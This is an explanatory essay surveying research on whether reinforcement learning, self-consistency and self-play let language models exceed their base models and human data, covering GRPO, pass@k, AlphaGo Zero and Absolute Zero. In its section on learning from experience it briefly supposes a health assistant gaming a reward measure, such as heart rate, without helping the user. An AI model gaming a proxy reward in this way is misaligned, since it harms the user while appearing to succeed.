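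Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested the method on a wider range of models. Rewarding the majority answer helped only the versions of Qwen specialised in mathematics. One general-purpose Qwen model improved for a while on science questions but collapsed after 500 steps, as its answers converged on a single output. Rewarding a model for its own certainty was worse and led to collapse in every setting.

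The success Shafayat and colleagues reported therefore depended on what the model had learned before the training began. Qwen2.5-Math had already been trained on about a trillion additional tokens of mathematical text. Rahman and colleagues found the same dependence when they replaced some of the correct answers used for rewards with each model's own most common wrong answer. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models still improved when 70% of the answers were wrong. Llama models did worse on the same subjects once half the answers were wrong, as did Qwen models on less familiar problems about graphs.

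The Llama models produced more varied solutions than the Qwen models and reached the maximum training reward sooner, but improved less on new problems, so a lack of variety does not explain their failure. Rahman and colleagues had another language model judge whether each written solution supported its final answer. In mathematics, many of Llama's correct answers came with reasoning that did not justify them, which suggests that the model had memorised the answers.

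To test this explanation, Rahman and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on worked solutions to 43,500 problems. After that, the model could learn from rewards for matching its own most common answer. The mathematical text did not help when the solutions in the second stage left out the reasoning. The model's success also depended partly on outside checking, because the researchers had kept only worked solutions with correct final answers.

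Wen and colleagues took a related approach in 2025. They looked for labels that were coherent across many examples, without using human labels, rather than rewarding repeated answers to one question. Wrong answers are less likely to be coherent across many examples than to agree on one question. For example, a model that answers "yes" to everything contradicts itself if the questions include whether A is larger than B and whether B is larger than A. But labels that follow a consistent false rule would also pass the test.

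### Can a model learn from inconsistencies in its beliefs?

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton thinks language models could improve a lot by making their beliefs consistent. In an interview with StarTalk (2026), he compared pretraining to the way early Go programs copied expert moves, and said that such programs could never become much better than the experts. Later programs improved by playing against themselves. Hinton said a language model could similarly improve without "external data" by reasoning from some of its beliefs to a conclusion and checking whether it believes the conclusion. If it does not, it has to change a premise, the conclusion or its way of reasoning.

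Hinton repeated the idea at a conference in New York in May 2026. He said that language models could become "hugely smarter without a lot more data" and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agrees (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*). Hinton told StarTalk that he believes Google's Gemini is already starting to work this way, but he described no experiment that shows it.

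The comparison with Go has a weakness. When two copies of a Go program play each other, the rules determine who won. When two beliefs conflict, nothing in the conflict determines which is false. For example, a model might treat all three of these statements as true:

A. Every metal is denser than water.

B. Sodium is a metal.

C. Sodium floats on water.

Any two of these imply that the third is false, because a solid piece of sodium can only float if it is less dense than water. Suppose the model starts out 90% confident in each, and treats them as independent. The probability that all three are true is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. Once the model notices the contradiction, it has to rule this combination out, and its confidence in each statement falls to

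(0.9 − 0.729) / (1 − 0.729) ≈ 63%

The model has learned that at least one of its beliefs is false, but it has no more reason to doubt one than another.

If a model is more confident in a false belief than in a true one, resolving the contradiction can lead it to reject the true one. Suppose it is 95% confident in each of A and B, because it has often read that metals are heavy and that sodium is a metal, but only 60% confident in C, that sodium floats. By the same calculation, its confidence falls to 89% in A and B and to 13% in C. The model becomes consistent by rejecting C, which is true, and keeping A, which is false because sodium is slightly less dense than water.

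Researchers have tried to remove contradictions from models' beliefs. Lecture slides from the University of Rochester describe a method that represents a model's beliefs and the logical links between them as a network. It then resolves the conflicts with the smallest possible change, where changing a belief counts for more if the model is more confident in it. IBM Research's *Teaching AI models to improve themselves* describes a team that fine-tunes models on their own text after checking its implications and logic. Either method can make a model more consistent, but neither logic nor the model's own confidence can make up for missing evidence about the world.

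Someone could settle the example by putting a piece of sodium in water. It floats, so C is true, but this doesn't settle whether A or B is false. A model that began equally confident in both would now give each a probability of about 49%. Further tests show that sodium conducts electricity and has the other properties that chemists use to identify metals, which establishes B. Together, B and C imply that A is false. The contradiction helped identify what to test, but resolving it required information from the tests.

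A real model has far more than three beliefs, and the others might partly replace an experiment. If the model has also learned that the density of sodium is 0.97 grams per cubic centimetre, and that lithium and potassium float too, it would have to reject all of these facts to keep A, so giving up A would require fewer changes. Hinton's method could therefore correct an isolated falsehood that conflicts with many well-supported facts, even if the falsehood is popular. The people who gathered those facts have already done the experiments, and the model would be applying evidence from its training text that pretraining had not fully used.

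The method works least well on a falsehood that belongs to a consistent set of false beliefs. Each belief in the set supports the others, so rejecting one may create more contradictions than rejecting a true observation that conflicts with it. Krestnikov's experiments concern pretraining rather than deliberate reasoning, but they show that consistency gives little protection against false answers that follow a rule of their own.

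Hinton's proposal is most convincing in mathematics. Mathematicians choose their axioms, so a model does not need an experiment to decide whether to accept them. If it correctly derives the negation of a conjecture from the axioms, the conjecture is false in that system. A proof checker can rule out mistakes in the derivation. In other fields, the premises are often as uncertain as the conclusion.

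Adding the right answer to a model's training text may not remove the wrong one. The models that Davidson and colleagues trained on new answers continued to accept the old ones. If a model worked out that some metals float on water, developers might also have to train it to reject the statement that every metal is denser than water.

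## Does reinforcement learning add abilities beyond the base model?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an outside check, such as a list of known answers or tests for a program, instead of a model's judgement of its own answers. Models trained this way score much higher in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about why. Some think the base model could already solve the problems and training only makes it succeed more often, while others think training gives the model abilities it did not have. If the first group is right, pretraining on human text limits what a model can do even after reinforcement learning.

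### How the training works

In a common form of RLVR, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same problem, for example eight. A verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training procedure then calculates an advantage for each answer, which shows how it did compared with the rest of the group:

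advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the tokens in answers with a negative advantage. The updated model then attempts more problems, and the process repeats.

If two of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Cai, Fang and colleagues point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) that a model therefore gets no signal from the problems it most needs to learn from.

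Very hard problems give almost no training signal, even if the model can occasionally solve them. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, only about 0.8% of groups of eight attempts will contain a right answer, so training would need about 125 groups, on average, to get a useful one. The model could still improve on the problem indirectly, by practising easier ones that need the same skills. Much of the disagreement is about how far this indirect improvement can go.

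### Measuring what a model can solve

To find out whether a model can solve a problem at all, researchers let it try many times. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a particular problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers do not know p, so they collect n answers, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are right. They then estimate

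pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no right answer. If two of 16 answers are right, there are 1,820 ways to choose four, and 1,001 of these include neither right answer, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 1,001/1,820, or 45%. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. Putting the observed success rate of 2/16 into the first formula gives 41%, and that shortcut is too low on average. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

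Training can raise a model's score on a single attempt while lowering its score over many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test on any given attempt. Its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts, is about 92%. After training, it always solves half of the problems and never solves the others, so it scores 50% however many attempts it gets. Training has made it far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but has nearly halved the number of problems it can solve in 256 attempts.

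High values of k can also make a model look more capable than it is, because some guesses will be right by chance. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@256 of about 23%. Guessing is much less of a problem in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

Repeated failure also doesn't prove that a model cannot solve a problem. If a model fails 128 times out of 128, its true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. After 1,024 failures, it could still be as high as 0.3%. Language models give at least a tiny probability to nearly any text, so with unlimited attempts almost any model would eventually write a correct solution by accident. Pass@k can only show what a model can do within k attempts.

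### Evidence that training only sharpens existing abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after RLVR. The models had 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models generally overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each.

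The trained models also solved few problems that the base models could not. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a base model with 7 billion parameters solved 23 when given many attempts. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school-level math problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of the problems, they found at least one solution with valid reasoning. They also checked the hardest AIME problems that the base model had solved, and found valid reasoning for five of the six they could judge.

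*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 29 school-level problems that a small Qwen model failed before RLVR and solved after it. The base model had been given one attempt at each problem, choosing the most probable token each time. When the researchers sampled 64 answers per problem, the base model solved all 29.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR methods make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They contrast this with distillation, in which a model trains on worked solutions from a stronger model. A distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, as one would expect if the teacher's solutions contained methods the student lacked.

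They also suggest why RLVR might be more limited than the reinforcement learning that produced superhuman Go programs. A Go program has at most a few hundred possible moves each turn and can start from random play. There are so many possible texts that a language model starting from random tokens would almost never earn a reward. It has to start from what it learned in pretraining, and if it strays far from that, it usually writes nonsense and gets a reward of 0.

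The evidence is good for the models and training runs in the study, but some of the benchmarks had few problems that the base models couldn't already solve. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, one base model solved 96.2% within 256 attempts, so RLVR could hardly have expanded the set of solvable problems there, even if it can elsewhere.

### What changes inside a solution

A model trained with reinforcement learning may write mostly the same text as its base model and differ only at a few important points. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. RLVR had raised the model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

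A hybrid system ran both models together and compared their most probable choices for each token. If these matched, the base model sampled the token as usual; otherwise, the hybrid used the trained model's choice. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet the hybrid reached a pass@1 of 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the improvement from training.

That 4% is still about 250 tokens in an average solution, and each one influences everything the base model writes afterwards. The hybrid's solutions were nearly twice as long as the base model's. Zhang and colleagues examined the borrowed tokens in 38 successful solutions and found that about three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording. Nobody knows how many of the borrowed tokens made a difference.

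The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word recovered 35% of the improvement. The word may have led the base model to continue in the style of someone working through a problem carefully, which was already present in its pretraining text. That part of the improvement fits the view that training only brings out existing abilities.

The rest was harder to reproduce. The trained model also wrote "Wait" more often, usually before checking something, but rules that forced the base model to write "Wait" at likely places cut its pass@1 to less than half. The trained model had learned when to begin a check, and perhaps when one was worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues also tried a sampling method that more strongly favours text to which the base model already assigns high probability. It gave no consistent benefit on AIME problems, but recovered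 about a fifth of the improvement on the easier MATH500.

At 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The hybrid solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. The hybrid also used more computation per attempt because it ran two models.

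The hybrid's score weakens one argument for the sharpening view, although Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the hybrid found solutions the base model could not find. The trained model's pass@256 was no better than the base model's, yet some of what it had learned apparently helped on more problems than it could solve alone. Its less varied answers could have hidden this benefit, but the experiment does not prove that they did.

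### How better steps could make new problems solvable

Both sides could be partly right, because small improvements in individual steps can greatly change the chance of completing a long solution. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model gets each one right half of the time. If the steps are independent and the model can't repair a mistake, its chance of solving the problem is

0.5^10 ≈ 0.1%

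It would probably fail even with 256 attempts, since its pass@256 would be only about 22%. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, the chance becomes

0.9^10 ≈ 35%

The model could already do every step of the problem, so training has only improved its existing skills. But it almost never solved the problem before training, and now it solves it in about one attempt in three.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this argument on four artificial systems of algebra, one of them based on a Rubik's Cube. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on problems that required two to five. Before training, the models failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After 100 training steps, they could solve 22.6% of those failed problems at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about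 60% on that 22.6%. The success rate on a whole problem closely followed the product of the success rates on its individual steps.

This is strong evidence that RLVR can make multi-step problems solvable without practice on them. It does not show that training created the skills used in each step, and Wang and colleagues accept that RLVR may add no new knowledge. Whether the result counts as a new ability depends partly on definition. For example, a person who can do each step of long division but always makes a mistake somewhere cannot yet do long division in any useful sense.

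Reinforcement learning may also create new steps by combining old ones. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied this in an invented language of 20 symbols, where rules replace a string of symbols with a single one. For example, two rules might be

ae → c

bc → a

A model that has learned both rules can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". It could also learn to go directly from "bae" to "a", which saves a step. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on individual rule applications, so they knew it had never practised such shortcuts. They then used GRPO to reward it for reducing long strings to the right symbol. Each solution could use at most 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time.

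Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check each step. They found that the model had learned a growing collection of valid shortcuts and reused them on new problems.

Training the model to imitate its own successful solutions worked less well. The model improved quickly at first but soon stopped improving, and it learned many invalid shortcuts. A solution can contain an invalid step and still end with the right symbol, and imitation trains the model on every step, including the invalid one. GRPO also trains on failed solutions, so it discourages steps that appear more often in wrong solutions than in right ones.

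Reinforcement learning produced shortcuts that were not in the pretraining text, but it did so reliably only if that text contained several reductions in a row. A similar number of isolated reductions did not work.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment using logic circuits and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They first taught the model to remove one component at a time. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long for this method, within 16 attempts each. Before, it had rarely solved such circuits even in 1,024 attempts. It also learned to simplify "X or (Y xor Y)" to X, a shortcut it had never needed in training, and applied it correctly in seven of the nine test circuits where the shortcut could help.

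These experiments provide the clearest evidence that RLVR can create new methods. However, the original models failed the hardest problems largely because of the limit on length. With more space, they might have solved some of them step by step. Training taught them a shorter way to do something they partly knew how to do, which is useful but a smaller achievement than discovering an unfamiliar principle.

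### Reaching problems the base model never solved

If a model lacks a necessary step, better accuracy on the other steps will not help, but longer training might eventually produce the missing step by chance. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the ProRL study found that prolonged reinforcement learning extended what models could solve on tasks where the base model was weak, such as puzzles built from letters on a grid. *RL Grokking Recipe* also reports that a model trained in stages learned to solve every problem in an artificial family designed to require new strategies. Both results come from unfamiliar puzzles, whereas Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which are already common in base models' training data.

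Another approach is to give the model a little help with problems slightly too hard for it. Cai and colleagues gave five models up to 256 attempts at each training problem. For each model, they chose 20 problems that it solved rarely or never, wrote solutions with the help of a stronger teacher model, and trained the model on those solutions. They then applied GRPO to a range of problems suited to the model's current level, and ran the whole procedure three times.

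Ordinary RLVR lowered the models' average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while the new procedure raised it by 9.8 points. In 538 cases, a base model had failed a test problem in all 256 attempts, and 226 of these became solvable. In 38 other cases, a model could no longer solve a problem it had been able to solve before, which left 350 cases unsolved at the end.

The result shows that a few examples can help a model past the point where reinforcement learning gets no signal. It does not show that reinforcement learning could have done this alone, because the teacher's solutions may have supplied the missing methods. The starting scores were also surprisingly low. One model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, yet it solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt. The test settings may have lowered its score, in which case some of the improvement could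 have come from adapting to those settings.

### More training and unfamiliar tasks

Yue and colleagues tracked a 7-billion-parameter model through a longer training run, using problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. All figures are percentages.

| Training steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
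| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps of reinforcement learning improved the model's score almost as much on new problems as on its training problems. The next 300 steps added 16.4 percentage points on the training problems but only 3.2 on new ones, while the number of new problems the model could solve within 256 attempts kept falling.

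The small training set may have caused this apparent plateau. It contained 2,000 problems, and each step used 128 of them, so the model went through the whole set about 29 times and probably memorised much of it. A developer with far more problems would not have to repeat them so often, but the table cannot show how much that would help. Yue and colleagues also got slightly better pass@k scores when the model wrote 32 answers to each problem during training instead of eight, which uses more computing power to explore a wider range of solutions. The base model still did better at large k, and they leave open whether much larger training runs would change this.

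Longer training helped in some other experiments. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* describes a run that seemed to have levelled off, but another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. The paper describes this as a modest but real improvement in reasoning, whereas most of the earlier improvement had come from learning to present answers in the required format. In the invented language, the model began to use more shortcuts only after about 5,000 rounds of training, and shortcuts became more common than single steps only after about 12,500, so a short run would have missed the change. These experiments used different models and tasks, so they do not give a general formula for how performance rises with computing power.

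The gains from RLVR transfer to some problems outside its training set. The model in the table also improved from 34.5% to 76.3% on MATH500, although better formatting may account for part of this. But in the experiment on artificial algebra, Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had mastered, because GRPO rewards a higher average score even if particular skills decline.

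What transfers may depend on whether the model has learned to reason or only to answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle. They measured how much the written reasoning mattered by cutting it short at different points and recording how much the probability of the final answer changed. On 19 of the 40 kinds, the reasoning became less important during training. On puzzles where the reasoning ended up vague and unimportant, a model trained to answer directly did about as well.

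Improvement on those tasks can't be explained by more reliable written steps, because the answer hardly depended on what the model wrote. The model had apparently found a quicker way to the answer, which might not work on a longer problem of the same type. On tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points, however, the answer consistently came to depend more on the written reasoning. Yu and colleagues also found that training on a few good worked examples before RLVR made the model depend more on its reasoning.

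None of these experiments tested whether practice in mathematics or puzzles improves a model's judgement in a field such as law, so they offer little evidence about transfer to distant subjects.

### Does the distinction matter in practice?

Whether reinforcement learning adds a new ability or makes an existing one more reliable matters little to someone who needs one answer and cannot check it. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts is useless to that person, who cannot tell the right answer from the 999 wrong ones. A trained model that solves it one time in three might be useful.

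If answers can be checked automatically, the base model's rare successes become useful, and RLVR mainly saves computing power. In a larger set of tests by Zhang and colleagues, the trained model solved 19.8% of the AIME problems in one attempt, and the base model solved 20.8% in four. With 64 attempts, the trained model did about as well as the base model did with 128. Training therefore cut the number of attempts this small model needed by a factor of two to four. This is useful but does not suggest a fundamentally different level of ability.

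The distinction matters more for predicting a plateau. If RLVR can only make existing successes more frequent, its benefits should run out as a model becomes reliable at everything its base model could occasionally do. Even then, there would be plenty of room to improve, since the trained model in the table solved 28.3% of new problems in one attempt, while the base model solved 69.1% within 256 attempts.

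If getting individual steps right more often brings harder problems within reach, reinforcement learning can raise the limit on what a model can solve. A model that gets each step right half of the time would solve a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts. At 90% per step, it would succeed about 12% of the time, and nearly two-thirds of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one right answer, so the model could learn from the problem directly. If this training raised its accuracy on each step to 99%, it would solve the problem 82% of the time and could move on to longer ones.

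This process stops when a solution needs something the model can't produce by chance or build from what it knows, such as the result of a new experiment. It might stop much earlier if mistakes are not independent, or if training on some skills damages others.

The published experiments cannot establish how far reinforcement learning has taken the leading models beyond their base models. Most used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and several of the training runs lasted only a few hundred steps. Many used Qwen models, some of which had already been trained on a great deal of mathematical text, leaving less for reinforcement learning to add. The leading laboratories have far more computing power and practice problems, but they do not publish enough about their training runs for outsiders to compare each model with its base model.

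Exceeding a base model is also different from exceeding people. A base model might occasionally write a correct proof that no person has written, and RLVR could make such proofs common without adding any ability in the strict sense. A trained model could also learn something that its base model could never do but that any good student can. Comparing a trained model's pass@k with its base model's therefore cannot show whether reinforcement learning has taken the model past a human ceiling.

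## What do systems that learn without human examples show?

Board games give a clearer test of whether reinforcement learning can take a system past human ability, because a program can play against the best people in the world. Go is especially useful because DeepMind built some Go programs that first learned from human games and one that did not. Go also partly tests the argument from missing experience, which holds that people gain some knowledge only by acting in the world.

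### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. DeepMind's first successful Go program, AlphaGo, beat the European champion in October 2015. DeepMind had trained a neural network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it with reinforcement learning. A stronger version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

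Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero in 2017. They used no human games to train it. Its network started with random settings, so its first moves were random too. For any position, the network estimates how good each move is and who will win. Before playing a move, the program uses these estimates to guide a search through 1,600 simulated continuations, which usually finds a much better move than the network's first guess. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, and the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

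(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction of it. For each move a, p(a) is the probability the network gave it, and π(a) is the probability the search gave it. The first term trains the network to predict the winner. The second trains it to choose immediately the moves it previously needed a search to find. A better network then makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

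| Program | Started from human games | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Beat leading professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days of training | No | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network, 40 days | No | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games, overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, whereas AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, but this result does not isolate the effect of human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design.

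For a fairer comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict moves from human games. On professional games, its first choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training. Yet AlphaGo Zero beat the player built on this network within its first 24 hours of training. A network trained to predict human moves gets credit for copying a professional's mistakes, whereas AlphaGo Zero got credit only for winning and for matching the results of its own search. Pretraining a language model resembles training a network to predict human moves.

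AlphaGo Master used the same network design and training method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and relied on some features that people had designed. It still became far stronger than the players it first learned from, so learning from human examples did not limit it to human-level play once reinforcement learning followed. Its 89–11 loss to AlphaGo Zero suggests that starting from human games can hold a program back, but the hand-designed features may also have contributed to the loss.

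AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people know about Go, including standard sequences of moves in the corners, and then came to prefer variations that professionals had not known. It learned in a different order from people. Beginners learn early about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones across the board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training.

### Why Go suits this kind of training

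AlphaGo Zero could practise on this scale because its developers gave it the exact rules, so it could calculate the position after any move without a real board or a human opponent. It played 4.9 million games in three days, which would have taken one system about 560 years in the physical world at an hour per game. It ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds to choose a single move, whereas Edison had to test each of his 1,600 filament materials physically.

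A game of Go also has a definite winner, but Silver and colleagues still had to replace the usual human scoring rules during training, because those rules can be unclear when a game ends before the players have settled their boundaries. A precise rule gives every game a result, even one between two players who move at random, so AlphaGo Zero could start learning from its first games.

Chess and the Japanese game shogi share these features, and DeepMind extended the method to both in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). The level argument fails for such games, since these programs reached superhuman strength without any human examples. The programs are much weaker evidence about missing experience, because everything AlphaGo Zero learned about Go followed from rules its developers supplied. Nobody can supply complete rules for how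 a new drug will affect a patient.

### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities, but doubt that it can produce superhuman intelligence across many important tasks. They describe progress from human data alone as "demonstrably slowing", but give no measurement of it.

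The strongest argument in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is that if an expert scores a system's proposals before anyone tries them, the system cannot learn to make proposals that are better than the expert realises. The paper calls for "grounded" rewards instead, which measure what happens when a proposal is tried. For example, instead of having an expert score a cake recipe by reading it, someone could bake the cake and taste it. Both methods depend on a person, but tasting the cake can reward a recipe that the expert would have rejected.

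Silver and Sutton apply the same reasoning to errors that a system inherits from people. A system trained on human thinking from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events in terms of spirits. People moved beyond such ideas by testing them against the world, and without similar tests, they argue, a system would remain an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge.

AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Because it started from human proofs, AlphaProof is more like AlphaGo Master, which also started from human examples, than AlphaGo Zero, which used none.

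Sutton is more critical of language models as a starting point. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods that exploit computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. In a September 2025 podcast, quoted in slides by Rogers, he said that language models use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". If the historical pattern holds, systems that learn from experience will overtake language models. Silver expressed a similar view at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, where, according to Physics World, he said that giving a system existing human knowledge does not answer the question of "how it can learn for itself to solve problems".

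The hardest step is moving from games to the real world. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered simulations with precise rewards but did not progress to open-ended problems. They think that progress is now possible because AI agents can operate computers, and because the world offers many measurements that could serve as rewards, such as exam results, energy use and heart rate. A user would state a goal, and a neural network would combine suitable measurements into a reward and adjust it in response to the user's feedback.

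The proposal still depends on choosing good measurements. A drug that slowed the heart could improve a health assistant's score without making the user fitter, and the user might not notice. Real-world experience also takes time to gather. Silver and Sutton give the example of trials for a new drug, and suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI's self-improvement.

A world model, which predicts the consequences of actions, could reduce the number of real trials a system needs by letting it compare plans before carrying one out. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wants systems to learn world models largely from video and other sensory data. He does not expect language models alone to reach human-level intelligence. A learned world model would partly replace the easy simulation available in Go, where a program can work out the result of each move exactly from the rules. But a learned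 model can be wrong, and a system that plans with a faulty one may choose actions that work only in the model's predictions.

### Robots that outdo their operators

Robots are a small physical test of whether a system can learn more than people can show it. Developers often train robots to imitate a person operating them by remote control, which fails if the person cannot do the task that way. Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, chose three such tasks: moving a plate of eight small tomatoes, passing a marker between two grippers and standing it upright, and pouring wine into a glass. With ordinary remote control, operators succeeded at most once in ten attempts at each task.

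The researchers had an AI coding agent write "guardrails", programs that adjust or limit risky commands, for example by preventing the plate from tilting too far. After each round of attempts, the agent revised the guardrails using video and records of the robot's movements. At one stage, the robot stood the marker upright in nine out of ten attempts but knocked it over while letting go, so the agent added a slower, steadier release. Operators eventually succeeded in 70% to 90% of attempts. After training on recordings from these sessions, robots completed the three tasks without an operator in 70%, 60% and 60% of attempts, with the guardrails still active.

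The robots could therefore learn tasks that people could not demonstrate without help. The coding agent could write the first guardrails from general knowledge, but it needed recordings of what went wrong to improve them. This supports the argument that text alone leaves out some necessary knowledge. The robots were still far from learning without people, because operators controlled them throughout data collection. A handful of attempts at three tasks also gives only a rough estimate of reliability.

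### Language models that set their own problems

Computer programs are a middle ground between Go and the physical world. They can express a huge range of problems, and a computer can run them to find out what they do. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used programs to train a language model on problems it set itself.

Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of them hidden. For example, the program might double a number and add 1, so an input of 3 gives an output of 7. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces 7, or write the program after seeing several pairs of inputs and outputs. Running the code checks the model's answer, so the method needs no human answers.

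The model also earns a reward for setting useful problems. If s is the share of its attempts at a problem that succeed, then

reward for the problem = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1

reward for the problem = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

A problem that the model solves in two out of eight attempts scores 0.75. One that it always or never solves scores 0, because the model would learn little from practising it.

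The method raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in programming from 40.2 to 50.4 on tests of mathematics and programming. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. The model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the method trained it only on programs. The best model trained on human-selected mathematics problems scored higher in mathematics, at 45.8.

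Larger models gained more, with an improvement of 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion. On tests similar to the practice problems, the smallest model seemed to level off, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from ordinary training on human-selected problems. The name *Absolute Zero* can be misleading because it refers only to this stage of training. All the models had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code.

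### Where self-play levels off

When a program learns Go by playing itself, its opponent improves along with it and the rules for winning never change. A language model that sets its own problems has a harder task, because it can earn rewards for problems that teach it nothing useful. According to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), models trained this way often improve quickly, then become unstable as the problems drift towards trivial or impossible. Another cause, according to *R-Diverse* (2026), is that problems can look new while requiring the same underlying skills.

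The lack of an outside check makes this worse. R-Zero, a successor to Absolute Zero, treats the model's most common answer as correct instead of checking answers by running code. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that R-Zero's problem-setter stagnated early, at about the time the model solving the problems plateaued. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that self-play for language models works remarkably well where a program can verify the answers.

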